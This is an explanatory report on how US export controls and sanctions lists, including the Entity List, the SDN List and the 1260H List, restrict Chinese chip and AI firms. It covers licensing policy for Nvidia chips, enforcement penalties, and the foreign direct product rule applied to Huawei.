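# US Entity Listings and Secondary Sanctions against Chinese Chip and AI Firms

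## The agencies, lists and terms involved

The US government keeps public lists of foreign companies, and being listed limits what others may sell to a company, buy from it or pay it. Chinese chip and AI firms appear on several of these lists. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (Sutter, 2025), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the government's efforts since 2018 to tighten the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced semiconductors, with listing firms a large part of that work.

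Two agencies administer most of the restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls the movement of goods, software and technology. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, can freeze a foreign firm's American assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. The Pentagon keeps a separate list, which mainly governs its own purchasing. The US government can also threaten to penalize outsiders, such as a bank in a third country, if they keep dealing with a target.

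### What an AI chip depends on

An advanced AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre chips or Huawei's Ascend series. No company makes one alone. The designer lays out billions of transistors using electronic design automation (EDA) software. The main suppliers of this software are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, and SMIC is the main Chinese alternative.

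The processor is of little use without high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply. CXMT, China's leading maker of the type of memory used in the stacks, is the obvious domestic alternative.

Foundries and memory makers need production equipment. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a silicon wafer. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers.

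American firms are strong in chip design, design software and equipment, and weaker in leading-edge manufacturing and memory. Washington can enforce its controls on design software largely at home. In July 2025 Cadence admitted selling design tools to an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which was on the Entity List, and the penalties and forfeitures came to $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). To control Taiwanese foundry output, Korean memory and Dutch lithography, the United States needs either the cooperation of allied governments or a legal claim over goods made in their territory. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, McGuire (2025) argued that such claims had worked and that Washington should extend them because allied controls still lag behind American ones.

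### Two legal systems

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 empowers the Commerce Department to regulate exports of goods from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also provides for a list of foreign persons whom the government judges a threat to national security and foreign policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites both powers in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). This rule postponed, until January 10, 2027, treating firms owned 50 percent or more by listed parties as if they were also listed.

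BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Items covered by these regulations are "subject to the EAR", and they can include products that have never been in the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, for example, a foreign-made item can fall under US control because US technology, software or equipment was used to make it. Whether the EAR apply depends on the item, so a foreign supplier generally breaks no US export rule by selling a listed firm something that is not subject to them.

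Financial sanctions mostly rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. To use it, the President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President can then issue an executive order restricting transactions and property within US jurisdiction. The emergency lapses after a year unless the President renews it, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Sanctions* (2025) explains. OFAC runs the resulting sanctions programmes.

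OFAC's blocking sanctions apply to a person or company, whatever goods are involved. When OFAC blocks a company, it freezes the company's property and bans Americans from dealing with it, whether they are selling office chairs or etching machines. An Entity List entry, by contrast, does not freeze a firm's bank accounts. The two systems partly overlap, since section 744.8 of the EAR applies export licensing to some of the people and firms that OFAC has blocked.

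### Four lists

| List | Agency | Legal effect | Who must obey | A Chinese chip or AI firm on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS (Commerce) | Supplying items subject to the EAR requires a licence, which BIS will usually refuse | Anyone, in any country, who supplies such items | YMTC, flash memory (added December 2022) |
| SDN List (Specially Designated Nationals) | OFAC (Treasury) | Freeze on assets and ban on nearly all dealings | US persons, and others whose dealings pass through the United States | MizarVision, AI analysis of satellite images (added May 2026) |
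| NS-CMIC List (Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies) | OFAC (Treasury) | Ban on trading the firm's public securities; no freeze | US persons | Huawei Investment & Holding (ban in force since August 2021) |
| 1260H List (Chinese military companies) | Department of Defense | Bar on Pentagon procurement | The Pentagon and, through their supply chains, its contractors | CXMT, memory (June 2026 list) |

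A "US person" is a citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone physically in the country.

BIS added YMTC to the Entity List in the batch that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* describes. Huawei, the telecoms and chip company, is on three of the four lists. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2019. A January 2026 copy of OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* lists its parent company under the NS-CMIC programme, with the label "Non-SDN". The Pentagon's June 2026 list also includes Huawei, along with Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). A firm can therefore be under US restrictions for years without an SDN listing, the only one of the four that would freeze its assets.

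MizarVision, the SDN example, sells analysis of commercial satellite images. Liu, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the Treasury listed it for publishing images of US military activity during the war with Iran. The company then used the listing in a recruitment advertisement. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* described how it used AI to pinpoint aircraft and fuel depots. The example fits this report awkwardly because the listing did not concern chips, but it shows how OFAC often lists Chinese parties, mostly over other countries' wars and weapons. AlixPartners' *2025*, a consultancy's review of that year, counted more than 230 Chinese individuals and organisations designated under OFAC's Russia, Iran and North Korea programmes.

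The 1260H List takes its name from a section of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. Its June 2026 edition gave a short reason for each company's inclusion, usually a tie to the Chinese military or a state body, and DLA Piper (2026) names CXMT as one of the companies. The list is not a sanctions list. A designation does not by itself forbid any commercial transaction, as Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026) notes, though since June 30, 2026 the Pentagon may not buy from listed companies. A designation can also lead to inclusion on the NS-CMIC List, which is a stronger measure. Under a law of December 2025, the President must report every two years on whether 1260H companies qualify for that list, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026).

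The Pentagon also removes companies from its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies. The drug-services firm WuXi AppTec sued three days after the Pentagon designated it in June 2026 and won a preliminary injunction. The Pentagon removed it in November but reserved the right to list it again on other grounds, as Sputnik's *五角大楼将药明康德从1260H项下“中国军工企业”名单中移除* (2026) reported.

Besides these four, BIS keeps a Military End-User List, an Unverified List and a Denied Persons List, and OFAC has several smaller lists. One of OFAC's smaller lists, the Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List, matters for AI. On October 19, 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft of Google's AI trade secrets, among them the start-up Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, as IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reported. The legal basis was a separate statute on intellectual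 property. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) shows a full block on the property of venture funds tied to the case, but the entries are on the Menu-Based list, so a compliance officer who searched only the SDN List would have missed them.

### Primary sanctions, secondary sanctions and extraterritorial export controls

Primary sanctions are prohibitions that the United States enforces within its own jurisdiction. They bar US persons from dealing with a target. They can also apply to a foreign person who involves the United States in a transaction, such as a foreign bank that sends a prohibited dollar payment through New York.

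Baker Donelson's *Secondary Sanctions Can Prove Tricky for Both U.S. and Non-U.S. Companies* defines secondary sanctions as penalties on non-US persons for conduct that takes place entirely outside US jurisdiction. For example, a trader in Dubai might buy Iranian oil from an Iranian seller and pay in dirhams through a local bank, with no American party, dollars or American product involved. The US government can still put the trader on the SDN List, or threaten the bank's access to dollars, leaving them to choose between business with Iran and business with the US. CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2021) dates the first significant use of secondary sanctions to 2010, against Iran. The Atlantic Council (2019) observed that many foreign companies change their behaviour in response to the threat, before any penalty is imposed.

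Extraterritorial export controls also bind foreigners abroad, but they apply because of a product's link to US technology. In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that two German subsidiaries produced and that Bosch knew were for Huawei or its affiliates. Miller & Chevalier explain that the products needed US licences because major equipment in the plants was based on US-origin technology or software. Bosch had therefore broken a US rule that applied to it directly, whereas the Dubai trader breaks no US prohibition and only loses access to the United States.

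Measures reported as "sanctions" differ in which link to the United States the government relies on. If the link is a US person or a payment through a US bank, the measure is a primary sanction. If the link is the origin or manufacture of the goods, it is an export control. If there is no link, and the government instead threatens to shut a foreign party out of the American market or banking system, it is a secondary sanction.

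Press reports blur these categories, and experts classify them differently. The Congressional Research Service counts export controls as a form of sanction, while Voetelink (2022), in a chapter on the limits of extraterritorial jurisdiction, places economic sanctions under export control legislation. Specialists also disagree about where secondary sanctions begin, as the Atlantic Council acknowledged before choosing a definition. From 2001 until 2018, the government added to the confusion by running its dual-use export controls under IEEPA, the sanctions statute, because the older export law had lapsed.

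Some Entity List entries look like secondary sanctions. In November 2026 BIS listed the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed and six other entries in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand over a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced computing products, meaning passing them to users or uses the rules forbid. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) noted that BIS did not state that any diversion had happened. As with secondary sanctions, the target is a third-country intermediary, but Megaspeed loses access to items subject to the EAR, not to dollars.

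### Controls on a country and controls on a named firm

Even Chinese companies that are not on any list can have trouble buying advanced AI chips. BIS requires a licence to export advanced computing items to China, and to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The control depends on the chip's capabilities and on the buyer's location or headquarters. In January 2026 BIS relaxed it somewhat for certain advanced chips. It now reviews applications for these case by case if the exporter meets conditions on security, testing and production, whereas it previously presumed denial.

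An Entity List entry applies to a named party and usually covers far more than advanced chips. The Megaspeed entries require a licence "for all items subject to the EAR", including ordinary components and software as well as AI chips. They also carry a presumption of denial, meaning BIS will refuse unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Neither the AI developer DeepSeek nor CXMT was on the Entity List in June 2026, according to Malay Mail (2026). Suppliers could therefore sell them many ordinary items without a licence, but advanced chips still required one.

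Analysts disagree about which kind of control is better. The Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, argues for naming firms because industry then knows in advance whom to avoid, ordinary trade can continue, and prosecutors have a stronger case against a supplier who ignores the warning. McGuire argues that, for chipmaking equipment, lists of firms cannot keep up with the speed of China's construction or the complexity of its corporate structures, so only country-wide restrictions will work. He seems to be right about chipmaking equipment, because a machine's specifications stay the same when its buyer sets up a new subsidiary. But a country-wide rule also stops sales to buyers who pose no particular danger.

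Published counts put the number of Chinese parties on the Entity List at a little over 1,000. TMTPost's *U.S. Adds Two Chinese Firms to Export Control List* gives 1,065 on March 31, 2025, nearly a third of all entries, and AlixPartners put the figure at more than 1,000 at the end of that year. Kharon, a risk-data company, counted over 3,400 entries on the whole list in September 2025, which is consistent with that share. These numbers come from a news outlet and two private firms, not an official tally, and TMTPost's claim that only five Chinese entities were listed in 2018 cannot be right, since BIS added 44 in August of that year alone. The total has probably changed little since the end of 2025. BIS added nobody from October 2025 until at least June 26, 2026, which *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) identifies as the longest such gap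 since 2008, and none of the seven entries added in November 2026 is in China.

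## How an Entity List designation stops supply

An Entity List entry works through a firm's suppliers, so how much supply it stops depends on which licences BIS grants them.

### From proposal to publication

A listing begins with the End-User Review Committee, which the Commerce Department chairs. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy also sit on it, as does the Treasury where appropriate. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* sets out the procedure, in which the target has no part. Any member agency can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless every member agrees to wait. Adding a firm takes a majority. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to a more senior interagency committee, then to a review board, and finally to the President.

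BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* lets the committee list a firm without proof of wrongdoing. The committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the firm has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. American lawyers know the phrase "specific and articulable facts" from a 1968 Supreme Court case about when police may stop someone in the street. The regulation's examples include supporting terrorism, helping to produce weapons, and obstructing an end-use check, in which US officials verify where exported goods went. A firm can also qualify through no fault of its own, for instance because its government will not let the inspectors in. BIS (2008) expanded the grounds for listing in the same rule that gave listed parties an explicit right to ask for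 removal.

BIS then publishes the entry in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and it usually takes effect at once. BIS's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2025), for example, took effect on March 28, 2025, the day it appeared. Most federal agencies must publish a draft rule and invite comments first, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from this requirement. A comment period would also give the target several weeks to buy what it was about to lose access to. A decision has no legal force until it is published, so suppliers can still treat DeepSeek and CXMT as unlisted even though officials have approved listings for both.

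Getting off the list is harder than getting on because removal requires a unanimous vote. A listed firm can write to the committee's chair, and the members vote on the same timetable as for additions, but one agency's objection can keep the firm listed unless a more senior body overrules it. The committee does grant some requests, including one that led BIS to remove a person from the list by rule. A firm whose request is denied cannot appeal within BIS, and the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary form of court review. WuXi AppTec's quick injunction against the Pentagon would therefore be difficult to repeat against BIS.

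### The licence requirement and the review policy

The licence requirement applies whenever a listed firm is a party to the transaction, whether as purchaser, intermediate consignee, final consignee or end user. A sale through a listed distributor therefore requires a licence even if the eventual customer is not listed.

Many entries for Chinese technology firms require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including the residual class called EAR99, which covers low-technology goods that exporters can send to most of the world without a licence. For sales to unlisted customers, exporters can use "licence exceptions", which are standing permissions for such things as low-value shipments. BIS withdraws these for listed firms, except in narrow cases such as aircraft safety parts for listed Indian and Pakistani entities.

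Each entry also has a "License Review Policy" column, which shows how BIS will treat licence applications. It may list a presumption of denial, case-by-case review, or different policies for different goods. Two listed firms with the same licence requirement can therefore have very different chances of buying the goods it covers.

### The same chip for a listed and an unlisted buyer

Suppose Tencent and Zhipu each order a thousand Nvidia H200 chips for data centres in China. Tencent is on the Pentagon's 1260H List but not on the Entity List. Zhipu, which develops AI models, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. Licence applications to supply it with any item subject to the EAR face a presumption of denial.

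Nvidia needs a licence for Tencent's order because of the country-wide control on advanced chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review only for chips below two limits. A chip's "total processing performance", which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on, must be under 21,000. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can draw data from its memory, must be under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

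The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia's published specifications. Its score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it is within both limits. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a score of roughly 36,000 and a bandwidth of roughly 8,000 gigabytes per second. It exceeds both limits, so BIS still presumes denial of license applications for it.

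Nvidia must also certify a good deal about the sale:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own orders, and the sale will not divert foundry capacity from chips for them.
- Total shipments of the model to China and Macau will not exceed half of what Nvidia has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States before export.
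- The buyer will screen its cloud customers, so that parties under US end-user restrictions cannot use the chips remotely.

If Nvidia can show all this, Tencent's order has a reasonable chance of approval. Zhipu's order also needs a licence under its Entity List entry, and § 744.11 directs officials to apply that entry's review policy in addition to any other. Zhipu's order therefore still faces a presumption of denial, whatever the laboratory finds. Zhipu also can't rent the same chips from Tencent, at least if Tencent keeps the promise about screening.

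| Order | Buyer not on the Entity List | Buyer listed with a presumption of denial for all items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary component subject to the EAR | Usually no licence needed | Licence needed; denial presumed |
| H200 sent from the United States to a data centre in China | Licence needed; case-by-case review | Licence needed; denial presumed |
| H200 sent from a third country to China | Licence needed; denial presumed | Licence needed; denial presumed |
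| H200 sent to a Chinese firm's data centre outside China | Licence needed; denial presumed | Licence needed; denial presumed |
| B200 sent to China | Licence needed; denial presumed | Licence needed; denial presumed |

For the newest chips, a listing adds little to the country-wide control. It makes the most difference for the H200 and the ordinary goods in the first row. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the relaxation covers only exports from the United States, which is why the third row shows a different result for the same chip and buyer. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States for testing before it can sell them to China. The US government also takes a share of these sales, which President Trump announced in December 2025 he would allow in return for a 25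 percent fee, according to JD Supra.

The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit earlier export limits, has had a more erratic history. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip. The administration reversed course three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Demand had largely gone by then. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and by its filing of November 2025 had sold only about $50 million of H20s under licence, according to Game Industry Library's *Nvidia 10-Q Q3 FY2025* (2025). The H20 is far below the performance limits in the January 2026 rule, but the rule probably does little for it. The quota is half of a chip's American sales, which are very small for the H20 because Nvidia built it for Chinese customers.

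### Approvals and deliveries in 2026

Licence records are normally confidential, but Commerce must give them to the leaders of the relevant congressional committees on request. The Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power* describes a Democratic request for records on the chip sales. Republicans released the figures in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Suppliers had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to December 2025 through May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

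All four firms are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, the 1260H List. McGuire, who had earlier argued for country-wide controls on chipmaking equipment, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that over 30 percent of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. That share is correct for approved chips, since the four firms' allotments total 272,000, but the records do not show how many chips arrived. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that the Pentagon listed some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences. The 1260H List does not restrict exports. Washington could use Entity List entries to stop these four firms from buying H200s while still allowing sales to their competitors.

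*Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report in *The Information* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 exports, in some cases over other departments' objections. In a BIS statement on the January rule, Kessler argued that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Few of the approved chips reached China in the first half of the year. Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August, and that each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. That requirement seems to conflict with the fourth row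 of the table. Hong Kong may explain this, because the EAR treat it as part of China but Beijing does not count it as the mainland, and H200s were accumulating there by November. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's Hopper family to China in its latest quarter, but has since halted shipments (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). In late 2026, an unlisted Chinese firm may therefore be unable to get an H200 even with American permission.

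### What SMIC and Huawei could still buy

BIS added SMIC, China's largest foundry, to the Entity List on December 18, 2020, citing its ties to the Chinese military. The entry required a licence for all items subject to the EAR, but the Commerce Department said it would presume denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and BIS would decide other applications case by case. The nanometre figure is a generation label, and smaller numbers mean denser, more advanced chips.

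The word "uniquely" was the policy's main weakness. A chip factory uses hundreds of machines, and many of them can be used for several generations of chips. Taiwan News cited a consultant who noted that some tools for 14-nanometre chips could also make 7-nanometre ones. Such a tool is not *uniquely* required for the advanced process, so the presumption did not apply to it. Within three days, Senator Marco Rubio and Representative Michael McCaul complained of "dangerous loopholes" and asked Commerce to rewrite the entry. SMIC told investors that the listing would hurt its work on advanced chips but not its operations or finances in the short term. SMIC later produced 7-nanometre chips.

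The first licensing figures support the critics. The House Foreign Affairs Committee released them in October 2021, and Reuters reported them. They cover November 2020 to April 2021:

| Customer | Licences approved for its suppliers | Stated value | Share of applications approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 113 | About $61 billion | 69 percent |
| SMIC | 188 | Nearly $42 billion | Over 90 percent |

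The dollar values of the licences overstate actual shipments, because a licence states the most that a supplier may ship over several years and many suppliers ship much less. SMIC's entire revenue in 2020 was about $3.9 billion, so it was never going to buy $42 billion worth of goods in that time. The approval rates are more informative, since they show that BIS was refusing fewer than one in ten applications to supply a company it had just accused of helping the Chinese military.

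Huawei's rate was lower because BIS was trying to keep it out of 5G, the latest generation of mobile networks. But under § 744.11, officials still consider applications case by case for certain foreign-made items that support 4G and older equipment. Commerce can also tighten a review policy while a company stays on the list. In May 2024, five years after listing Huawei, it revoked licences that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to the company.

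### Why suppliers obey

BIS can impose civil penalties on a strict-liability basis, so a supplier that ships without a required licence is liable even if it did not know it needed one. The maximum penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. BIS can also deny the supplier export privileges. If the violation was wilful, prosecutors can seek a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

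Several cases in early 2026 show how these rules apply to sales to SMIC. Kharon reports that Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian firm with no export compliance policy, sold SMIC polyvinyl alcohol brushes, an EAR99 item that chipmakers can use in production. A senior executive told BIS that the company had not known such sales were illegal, but it still paid more than $1.5 million. The German company Exyte paid $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had not realised that US rules could apply to goods sent from a distributor to a customer within China.

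Applied Materials had much more at stake. BIS had told the company by letter in September 2020 that it needed a licence to sell certain items to SMIC. According to the settlement agreement, Applied worried that waiting for one could put $1 billion a year in business at risk. It began partly assembling its ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, in the United States and sending them to its South Korean subsidiary for completion. Applied reasoned that a machine "substantially transformed" in Korea counted as foreign-made and was no longer subject to the EAR, since no other rule brought it back under US control. Substantial transformation is a concept from tariff law that the EAR do not contain.

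Applied and the subsidiary settled in February 2026 for $252 million. The penalty is capped at twice the transaction value, so the shipments must have been worth at least about $126 million. BIS obtained $300 million from Seagate in 2023 over hard drives for Huawei, and even more from ZTE, although Kharon calls the Applied settlement BIS's second-largest penalty ever.

A fine on that scale wipes out the gain from the illegal sales. It is less clear whether it would deter a company that expected to lose $1 billion a year by obeying, particularly when the fine comes more than five years after the first warning. The possibility of losing its export privileges probably deters a firm like Applied more, because it sells most of its machines abroad.

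### "Is informed" letters

The September 2020 letter to Applied was what exporters call an "is informed" letter. BIS can use one to notify a supplier that it now needs a licence for a particular customer, without publishing anything. Under § 744.11 it can do so if the customer may be a front for a listed firm, if a shipment looks like an attempt to get round a listing, or if the customer would itself meet the standard for listing. An official may give the notice orally if a written version follows within two working days. BIS added SMIC to the public Entity List three months after the letter to Applied.

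In April 2026 BIS used such letters against Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry. FDD's *Commerce Department Seeks To Undercut Chinese AI Sector by Targeting Chipmakers* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, draws on Reuters reporting that Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA received them. The letters halted equipment sales to several facilities of Hua Hong and its subsidiary Huali. Reuters had reported in March that Hua Hong had developed the capacity to make 7-nanometre chips, and the company was reportedly expected to take over some of SMIC's production of AI chips for Huawei.

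The letters legally impose a licence requirement. FDD calls them a ban, and on the first day they have the same effect as one because no supplier has a licence yet.

BIS can issue a letter quickly and without a public announcement, and can name individual factories in it, leaving Hua Hong's production of basic chips alone. But a letter binds only the company that receives it. FDD could not establish whether other American manufacturers had received one. A letter to Lam does not stop ASML and Tokyo Electron, which have continued to service machines or sell key inputs to Chinese chipmakers. Hua Hong has no published entry that it could ask the committee to remove.

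### ZTE and Fujian Jinhua

Two cases from 2018 show how fast a loss of supply can hurt a company. ZTE, which made telecoms equipment and phones and had about 75,000 employees, had pleaded guilty in 2017 over illegal shipments of American technology to Iran. Its settlement included a seven-year denial order, which BIS suspended as long as ZTE kept to the terms. A denial order is harsher than an Entity List entry because it bars a company from any part in transactions subject to the EAR and leaves suppliers almost no prospect of a licence.

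BIS activated the order on April 15, 2018, after concluding that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible. On May 9 ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its main operating activities had ceased. President Trump then intervened, and BIS lifted the order in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, placed another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. ZTE's revenue fell by about a fifth that year, and it lost some 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) after a profit of 4.6 billion yuan in 2017. Most of the loss was the penalty, so the shutdown and the drop in revenue are better measures of the supply cut's effect.

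Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed start-up building a memory-chip factory for about $5.7 billion. BIS put it on the Entity List at the end of October 2018, arguing that its chips, probably based on American technology, would threaten the US firms that supply memory for military systems. Within days, its Taiwanese partner UMC suspended their joint development work, and engineers from the American equipment makers began leaving the site. In early 2019, the *Financial Times* reported that Jinhua would stop production in March, before it had reached commercial volumes. Prosecutors had also charged the company with stealing trade secrets from Micron. A federal judge acquitted it in 2024, but BIS did not have to prove theft to list Jinhua, and the acquittal did not remove it from the list.

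ZTE was vulnerable because its products depended on parts it could not replace in a few weeks. Many of its phones used Qualcomm processors, and its network equipment needed American optical components. ZTE was also already subject to a suspended denial order, which BIS could activate without assembling a new case or winning a committee majority. Jinhua was vulnerable because its machines were still being installed, which required the manufacturers' own engineers, and its process technology was coming from UMC. It had no established product to sell while it looked for alternatives. By contrast, when SMIC was listed in December 2020, it had working factories, up to 18 months' worth of raw materials in store, and suppliers to whom BIS was prepared to give licences.

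## How US rules reach chips made in other countries

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List on May 16, 2019, and added 46 more affiliates that August. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) recounts that federal prosecutors in New York had charged the company with breaking US law and deceiving investigators. The listing required suppliers to get a licence before sending Huawei anything subject to the EAR. A temporary general licence, which BIS kept renewing until August 2020, let them keep supporting existing networks and phones. According to one trade group, as many as a quarter of rural US carriers used Huawei equipment.

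After the listing, Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept selling Huawei many types of advanced chips because they had produced the chips outside the United States, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Huawei also had its own chips, which its subsidiary HiSilicon designed with American software and foundries such as TSMC manufactured. Industry sources told CSIS that American suppliers were losing more business to these replacement chips than to the listing.

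### Counting American parts

An item made in the United States stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. For a foreign-made item, the exporter applies the *de minimis* test, which measures how much of the item's value is controlled American content. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets the usual threshold at 25 percent for goods going to China, and at 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries such as Iran. An item at or below the threshold is not subject to the EAR unless another rule covers it.

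Suppose a factory in Malaysia makes a network device that sells for $100. It contains $40 worth of American parts. Of these, $18 worth are "controlled", meaning they would need a licence to go to China whoever the buyer was. The other $22 worth are ordinary components. Only the controlled parts count:

$18 ÷ $100 × 100 = 18 percent

The device's controlled share is below 25 percent, so under this test the factory can sell it to Huawei without a licence, even though it would need one to send Huawei any of the same parts on their own. This is because exporters must leave the Entity List out of the calculation, so listing a company does not raise the controlled share of the goods it buys.

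If the device's market price falls to $70, the same $18 of parts makes up 25.7 percent of that price, and the device becomes subject to the EAR.

A more serious weakness of the test for chips is that exporters do not count the technology or source code used to design or produce a foreign-made item. HiSilicon could design a processor with American software and TSMC could make it on American machines, yet it might still have no American content under the test.

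### The product test and the end-user test

Whether the foreign direct product rule covers an item depends on how the item was made, regardless of what parts it contains. Before 2020, the rule mainly covered military and satellite items and goods controlled for national security reasons, when they were going to certain countries. The Huawei version can cover almost any chip, but only if the sale meets both a product test and an end-user test.

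An item can meet the product test in either of two ways:

- It is the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR. A chip layout produced with American design software is an example.
- It comes from a factory in which a "major component" is the direct product of specified US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

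A single machine can therefore be enough to bring a foreign-made chip under US rules, even if the machine was built outside the United States, for example in Singapore, from the specified American technology. When a company asked what "essential" meant, BIS replied that the term covers equipment used at any stage of production, from engineering to quality assurance.

The end-user test depends on what the seller knows or has reason to know. A sale meets it if Huawei or a listed affiliate is a party to the transaction, for instance as purchaser or end user. A sale also meets it if the item will go into, or help to develop or produce, anything Huawei makes, buys or orders. The test would cover a chipmaker's sale to an unlisted camera supplier if the chipmaker knew the cameras were for Huawei phones.

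If a sale meets both tests, the item is subject to the EAR, and Huawei's Entity List entry then requires a licence for it.

### The changes of May and August 2020

BIS introduced the Huawei version on May 15, 2020, by adding a footnote to the company's entries on the Entity List. At first it covered only items based on Huawei's own designs. A HiSilicon processor made by TSMC now needed a licence, but a standard processor designed by another company did not, even if TSMC made it on the same machines.

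SecurityWeek's *US Seeks to Cut Off China's Huawei From Global Chip Suppliers* reported that officials played down the rule's likely effect, with one at the State Department saying it would not necessarily deny Huawei the chips because suppliers could apply for licences. On the same day, officials announced that TSMC would invest $12 billion in an American factory. They said the two announcements were unrelated, but the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead thought both were part of an effort to keep key technology away from China and Huawei.

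On August 17 BIS dropped the design condition. Companies had complained that they could not tell whose design a chip was, because several firms often contribute to one. BIS also objected that foreign suppliers could still sell Huawei products that their American competitors could not. The rule now covered both finished chips and unfinished wafers made with American equipment, "no matter from whose design". BIS refused a trade association's request to exempt older generations of chips, such as those at 28 and 65 nanometres. It also listed 38 more Huawei affiliates, mostly branches of the company's cloud business and its OpenLab research centres.

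The table shows how the three steps affected different chips. It assumes that the foreign-made ones pass the de minimis test.

| Chip sold to Huawei | After May 2019 | After May 2020 | After August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made in the United States | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Designed by HiSilicon, made in Taiwan on American machines | No licence | Licence needed | Licence needed |
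| Designed by another firm, made in Taiwan on American machines | No licence | No licence | Licence needed |

### Why TSMC had to stop

The rule applied to a HiSilicon order at TSMC as follows:

1. HiSilicon, a listed Huawei affiliate, orders processors from TSMC. It is the purchaser, so the sale meets the end-user test.
2. TSMC makes the processors on machines from suppliers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. These machines are essential to production and are themselves products of the specified US technology, so the processors meet the product test.
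3. The processors are therefore subject to the EAR, even if they contain no American parts and never pass through the United States.
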